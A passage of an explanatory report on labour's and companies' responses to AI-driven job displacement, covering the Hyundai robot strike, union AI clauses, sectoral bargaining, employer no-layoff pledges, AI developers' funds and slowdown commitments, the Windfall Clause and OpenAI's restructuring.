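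More than 86 percent of the Hyundai Motor union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. Partial strikes began on 15 July. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) carries a report that this was the first time a humanoid robot had led to a stoppage at a car plant, though the strikes were also about pay. In August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years.

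The terms Hyundai announced for the tentative deal of 25 August included no veto. Hyundai said the two sides had agreed to "transparently share information on new projects" and to respond jointly to changes in the industry. They also agreed that AI and robotics were essential to the company's survival, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The pay terms were more specific, with workers to get 100,000 won ($72) a month more in base pay, a bonus of more than four months' salary and a lump sum of 12.5 million won (about $9,000), according to Vimal (2026), in *Hyundai Motor reaches tentative wage deal with union*.

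The strikes cost Hyundai an estimated 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales, so the union clearly has power. But it struck two years before the first robots were due, and they were due at a plant in Georgia that it does not represent. Hyundai can learn to use Atlas there whatever happens in Korea. The union bargains over wages every year, so unlike the Hollywood actors, it can raise the subject again before the robots reach its own members.

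### What happens when an employer breaks the rules

Unions have won most clearly when employers skipped required procedures or didn't pay for work. In 2024 the news organisation Politico began publishing AI-written summaries of live political events, and later offered subscribers a tool that wrote policy reports. Its union contract required 60 days' notice of such tools and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. The union filed a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer had broken the contract, and won in arbitration in late 2025. According to Axios, management dismantled the tools, more than a year after the first summaries appeared.

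In Las Vegas, casinos installed automatic drink dispensers, and cocktail servers recorded the bartending work they still had to do around the machines. Arbitrators gave them the largest awards in UNITE HERE's history. Harrison writes that the awards made the machines a losing proposition for the companies. The servers only had to show that they were doing work the casinos had not paid them for, not that a machine had taken anyone's job.

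Unions reported both of these cases, and they have little reason to publicise the ones they lose. Still, the kind of evidence probably affected the outcomes, because an arbitrator can check whether a notice arrived or who poured a drink, but must guess how many people an employer would have kept if it hadn't bought the software.

### How many workers have such clauses

Few American workers could use any of these clauses. Unions represented 16.5 million people in 2025, the most in 16 years but only 11.2 percent of the workforce, according to Economic Policy Institute figures cited by Axios. Coverage is lowest in some of the work most exposed to AI, at 4.4 percent in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance, compared with about 36 percent in education and libraries.

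There is no official count of contracts with AI terms. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has between 85 and 90 such contracts. About two thirds of UNITE HERE's members now have technology rights, up from a quarter at the end of 2019. Together, the writers', actors', Kaiser and UNITE HERE agreements cover roughly 430,000 people, or about 0.3 percent of American employees. Including other unions would raise the total, but even if every union contract had a strong AI clause, nearly nine in ten workers would not be covered.

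### The case for sectoral bargaining

Bargaining for a whole industry at once can reach more people. American labour law is built around single workplaces, and Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* notes that it has no dedicated way to unite workers across an industry. Two advocacy groups made proposals in the autumn of 2026. In the Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, Aurelia Glass argues that high union membership sometimes isn't enough to protect workers during technological change, and that sectoral bargaining can help.

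The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* starts with ordinary union rights. It recommends that Congress pass bills such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to organise and to win a first contract. The institute published the proposal with the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, also favours stronger unions. In *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, Ramamurti, a former White House economic adviser, suggests the more limited step of sectoral bargaining over the use of AI alone.

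The economic argument for these proposals is stronger than their proponents' loyalties might suggest. Sectoral terms would keep rivals from undercutting a firm that pays its displaced workers. They could also cover future firms, including those that rely on AI from the start.

Employers object that one set of rules can't suit firms that use AI in different ways, and that it would bind companies whose staff never voted for a union. They also worry about speed, the concern Kaiser's managers raised most often. A four-year contract could outlive several generations of software. Restaurant owners made similar arguments about cost and control in California, where a 2022 law created a council to set pay and conditions across the fast-food industry. They gathered enough signatures to suspend the law, and in 2023 settled for a weaker council and a $20 minimum wage.

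The objection about speed is a good reason to keep detailed rules about particular tools out of a sectoral contract. It is much weaker against a levy or a severance scale, which would apply whatever software each firm chose. Work could still move abroad or to freelancers outside the agreement.

Some doubts about sectoral bargaining come from the labour side. The Nation's *How Workers Can Achieve Real Power* asks what would happen if the two sides could not agree, or if a hostile administration ran the system. It also warns that national minimums could become the most that anyone gets, and favours building up unions workplace by workplace. In finance, where unions represent about one worker in ninety, that approach could take decades. A sectoral system could start sooner, but Congress would first have to decide who should represent workers without a union.

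Hollywood already has something close to sectoral bargaining, since the major studios negotiate together and the unions' contracts apply to nearly all their productions. The actors still could not get the studios to accept the Tilly tax. Bargaining for a whole industry stops one studio from undercutting another, but it does not give the union more power over the studios as a group. To gain that power, the actors would have needed a credible threat to strike over a technology that had not yet replaced them in many roles.

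## Pledges by employers and AI developers

Most workers have no union, so any restraint by the firms that automate their jobs has to be voluntary. Since 2025, several large employers have said they will retrain workers or shrink their workforces without layoffs, and AI developers have promised money and called for a more gradual transition. Such pledges can cover workers who have no union contract, but firms are usually free to abandon them.

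### Employers that shrink without layoffs

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has reduced its staff mainly through attrition. It largely stopped hiring as it adopted AI, and its workforce fell from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 2,907 by November 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had told staff that some of the savings would go toward their pay. Average pay rose by about 60 percent, though perhaps partly because lower-paid people had left. To shrink that much without layoffs, Klarna had to lose about a fifth of its staff each year, and a firm that lost 5 percent a year would have taken more than twelve years to shrink by the same proportion.

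In February 2025, DBS, Singapore's largest bank, said that AI would let it cut about 4,000 contract and temporary posts over three years as assignments ended, but that permanent staff would not be affected. DBS had 8,000 to 9,000 contract and temporary workers, so the cuts would remove nearly half of their posts.

Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, has argued more openly than most executives for slowing the replacement of workers. At Davos in January 2026 he warned that rapid AI layoffs could cause "civil unrest", as Fore reported in *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people* (2026). He gave the example of the roughly 2 million American truck drivers, and thought companies should phase out their jobs over time while retraining them. He said he would accept government limits on replacing workers with AI if necessary "to save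 society", but preferred local incentives. In February he conceded that driverless trucks would save lives and fuel but still opposed eliminating the jobs all at once, according to Fortune (2026).

Dimon says he has a plan to retrain and relocate displaced JPMorgan staff and support their incomes, but he has not promised to avoid layoffs. He expects the bank to employ fewer people in five years. Banking Dive puts its headcount at 318,512 at the end of 2025, about 1,300 more than a year earlier. If 5 percent left each year and the bank hired nobody, it could shrink by more than 70,000 people in five years without dismissing anyone. Avoiding layoffs will be harder in departments where AI removes work faster than people leave.

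Few of these promises have required much sacrifice so far. Fore cites a count by the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which employers attributed only about 55,000 job cuts to AI in 2025.

### Changes of mind

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to the workplace tribunal. In August, the bank apologised and let the staff choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other posts and leaving. It confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to think it no longer needed the jobs.

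The union did much to bring about the reversal, which covered only about one in a thousand of the bank's jobs. The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, warned that "this is no victory lap", according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

Other employers have changed course without union intervention. Siemiatkowski said in May 2025 that Klarna's focus on cost had lowered the quality of its customer service, and the company began recruiting human agents again. But it planned to use them on flexible terms, as Uber does with drivers, so the new jobs were less secure than ordinary employment. IBM paused hiring in 2023 for back-office jobs that AI might take over, then said in February 2026 that it would triple its US entry-level hiring that year.

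Salesforce, a business software company, moved in the opposite direction. In the summer of 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, doubted that AI was replacing people on a large scale. By September he said the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents handled much of the work, though it moved some of these people to other jobs. In all these cases the employer seems to have been responding to how well the software worked, and workers get little protection from a promise that lasts only until the software improves.

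### Why Lincoln Electric kept its promise and IBM did not

Lincoln Electric, an Ohio maker of welding equipment, has had a formal employment guarantee since 1958. It promises at least 30 hours of work a week to American employees with three years' service. In return they accept transfers to other jobs, overtime when the company is busy, and shorter hours when business is slow. Much of their pay comes from piece rates and a yearly bonus that depends on profits, so labour costs fall in a bad year without layoffs.

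Lincoln kept the guarantee through the recession of the early 1980s, when its sales fell by about 40 percent. It cut hours and sent some factory workers out to sell welding machines. It also kept the guarantee through the recession of 2009. But the guarantee never covered the company's foreign plants, several of which it closed in the 1990s after an expansion abroad went badly.

IBM had a similar tradition but less room to adjust. Its workforce peaked at about 405,000 in 1985 and fell to about 300,000 by the end of 1992, mainly through early retirement, buyouts and attrition. By then customers were abandoning the mainframe computers that earned most of its profits, and it lost about $5 billion in 1992. It began laying people off in 1993, and its new chief executive, Louis Gerstner, announced another 35,000 job cuts that July.

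Lincoln's guarantee lets the company cut hours by a quarter almost at once, whereas IBM took seven years to cut its headcount by that much. Cutting everyone's hours works best when the lost work will return. If a machine permanently removes a quarter of the work, everyone stays on short hours until enough people leave or the company finds something else to sell. A firm that copied Lincoln's guarantee in response to AI would therefore also need attrition or growing sales.

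### What developers say they will do

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that customers can use AI to do the same work with fewer people or to do more with the same people. He argues that a competitive developer has to serve both kinds of customer but may be able to steer some towards doing more, which "may buy us some time". He also suggests that firms reassign staff to avoid layoffs, and that in a much richer future they might keep paying people whose work no longer has economic value. Anthropic was considering such options for its own employees.

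In June 2026, Anthropic described how it tries to steer customers through training for their staff, tools that measure how well people use AI, and products meant to make users "more capable, not just faster" (Anthropic, 2026). It gave no figures for jobs saved.

Steering can keep everyone employed only if there is demand for the extra output. If AI doubles the number of claims each clerk can process, an insurer needs twice as many claims to keep all its clerks busy, and using the software creatively will not generate them. Steering is better suited to work such as software development, because companies often have long lists of projects they could not previously afford. Steering also costs the developer little, since the developer can charge for the AI whether or not the customer keeps its staff.

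Anthropic wants the government to step in as disruption grows. At about 5 percent unemployment, it proposes tax credits for companies that keep staff and move them into substantially different jobs. At about 10 percent, it would support regulations and incentives that slow displacement at individual firms. It argues that these would have to apply to every firm because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market."

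Waiting for 10 percent unemployment could mean acting too late. Anthropic cites the models of Lehr and Restrepo and of Beraja and Zorzi in support of its tax credits, but both models imply that restraint should begin at the start of the transition. Unemployment is also a poor measure of a hiring freeze, because graduates who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. Anthropic also suggests tracking labour force participation, wages and underemployment, which would capture some of this harm.

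OpenAI has concentrated on sharing the gains from AI. In an April 2026 paper it proposed a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes for top earners and taxes on companies' AI earnings, according to The Decoder. NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains* reports that it also wants governments to encourage trials of a 32-hour week without loss of pay. If AI raised output per hour by 25 percent, an employer could produce as much as before by cutting everyone's week from 40 hours to 32, or by keeping the 40-hour week and cutting a fifth of its staff. An employer that chose the shorter week would save nothing on wages, which explains why OpenAI thinks it would need an incentive.

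Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the paper a starting point, not a prescription (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). Critics told Fortune (2026) that it was a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The following month, Altman said that AI was unlikely to cause a "jobs apocalypse" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, 2026). A developer that expects modest job losses has less reason to make sacrifices to prevent them.

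Google DeepMind and Microsoft have offered fewer specific ideas about displacement. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that a slightly slower pace would help society prepare but would require coordination. Microsoft has emphasised training, and in 2023 it agreed to work with the AFL-CIO on policies for workers' skills.

### Money for research and training

AI developers have also committed money. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the company's two funds, and The American Bazaar reports the OpenAI Foundation's commitment. Google and Microsoft announced their commitments in 2025.

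| Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $200 million | Trials and evaluations of public policies |
| Anthropic | $150 million | Fellowships for people early in their careers |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million initially | Measuring AI's effects, helping workers change jobs, sharing the gains |
| Google | $1 billion over three years | AI education and training at American universities |
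| Microsoft | $4 billion over five years, partly in technology | AI training and tools for schools and non-profits |

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, expects to spend at least $1 billion within a year across four areas, only one of which is jobs, according to OpenAI. None of the donors has promised to compensate the people its own products displace. The training programmes teach people to use AI, so they may also bring the companies customers.

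Anthropic's fellowships help young people shut out of jobs by a hiring freeze. According to Fortune's *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (2026), the company plans to place 1,000 coaches with non-profits, which works out at $150,000 per coach. Research it funds could show which policies work, but the research fund gives displaced workers nothing in the meantime. Anthropic writes that voluntary action "isn't a substitute for a government response".

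### Holding a model back

No developer has publicly identified a model that it delayed or priced higher to protect jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic have mentioned the labour market as one reason for releasing models cautiously, but that is a general policy, not a specific decision that outsiders can check.

Anthropic has shown that a developer can choose to hold a model back. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems, browsers and other programs. The restriction gave the selected organisations time to repair their systems. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

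The method would be harder to use to protect jobs. Two months is enough to fix many software flaws, but hardly anyone changes occupation in that time. Safeguards can also detect a request to break into a computer, but a request to draft a letter looks the same whether it helps a secretary or replaces one. A developer would therefore have to delay the whole model, charge more for it, or put conditions on how customers treat their staff. The organisations with early access could meanwhile have used it to replace their own workers.

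By the summer of 2026 many people in the industry wanted the ability to slow AI development, but mainly for safety. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Amodei signed it, according to Fortune (2026), although in January he had called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". The two positions are compatible if governments impose the slowdown on everyone. He had already argued for export controls on chips and common rules for developers.

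OpenAI then slowed its most advanced work because of safety concerns, according to *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026). Altman told staff he hoped rivals would follow, though an agreement among them could raise antitrust problems (*Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*, Free Press Journal, 2026). In September he said the shift would have a downside but was worth it to maintain confidence in American developers (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

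A slowdown of this kind might help workers indirectly by delaying models that could do more of their work. But employers could still make fuller use of the models they already have, which may be good enough for many jobs.

### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI made the most developed proposal for AI developers to share their profits. They suggested that firms sign a binding promise, before anyone knows which of them will succeed, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits for the benefit of humanity.

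They measured profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In an illustrative schedule, a firm pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world product and 1 percent on the part between 0.1 and 1 percent. It pays 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. If *P* is its profit and *Y* is world product, a firm in the 20 percent band pays:

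0.01 × 0.009*Y* + 0.20 × (*P* − 0.01*Y*)

With a world product of $120 trillion, the schedule gives:

| Yearly profit | Share of world product | Payment | Share of profit paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | $0 | 0% |
| $200 billion | 0.17% | $0.8 billion | 0.4% |
| $1 trillion | 0.83% | $8.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $3 trillion | 2.5% | $371 billion | 12.4% |

Alphabet, Google's parent, earned about $132 billion in 2025 and would have owed about $120 million on these figures. Even a firm with a profit of $1 trillion would keep 99 percent of it. Supporters see the high threshold as an advantage because agreeing to the clause costs firms little while such profits are still unlikely. The actors' union tried the same approach with the Tilly tax, but the studios refused.

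The threshold also makes the clause a poor remedy for displacement. People could lose their jobs years before any developer earned that much. If developers compete hard, most of the gains will go to companies that use AI and their customers, and the clause might never apply, however many people lose work. Any money it raised would be for humanity in general, and displaced workers would have no special claim to it.

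The clause would also be hard to enforce. A firm could move profits to a subsidiary that had not signed, and it would have most reason to do so when the payments became large. John Bridge argued in 2022 that courts might have no effective remedy against a company that AI had made so powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues expected careful drafting and public pressure to help. Some critics would prefer a tax, which a legislature can apply to every firm and spend as voters wish. No major AI developer has adopted the clause.

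### What investors allow

From 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to its non-profit. But the company needed more and more capital, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have cut a planned $40 billion funding round by up to half if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. That October OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26 percent of the company.

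Removing the cap on investors' returns benefited the foundation more if OpenAI became moderately successful, because the foundation now owned a quarter of the company's value from the first dollar. It gave up much of its claim to the enormous profits that the cap was meant to capture, but received the right to extra shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI removed the cap after six years, before any investor had been required to give up a return.

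Company law leaves more room for restraint than executives sometimes suggest, because directors who describe it as good for the company in the long run can usually defend it in court. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), shareholders sued Henry Ford, who wanted to cut the price of his cars and employ more people instead of paying special dividends. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a business exists mainly for its shareholders' profit and ordered a dividend of about $19 million, but it let Ford expand his factories.

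OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This gives them more legal protection than directors of an ordinary corporation if they delay a product for workers' sake, but nothing obliges them to do so. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike the balance, so a displaced worker has no claim.

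Financial pressure may limit restraint more than the law does. At Anthropic's June valuation of $965 billion, a policy that investors expected to reduce future profits by 1 percent would take almost $10 billion off the company's value, nearly 28 times what it had just committed to research and fellowships. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, and the company has promised to match employees' share donations. These gifts could be worth far more than the funds announced so far, but they give nobody at Anthropic a reason to slow down, because the shares will be worth more if the company grows quickly.
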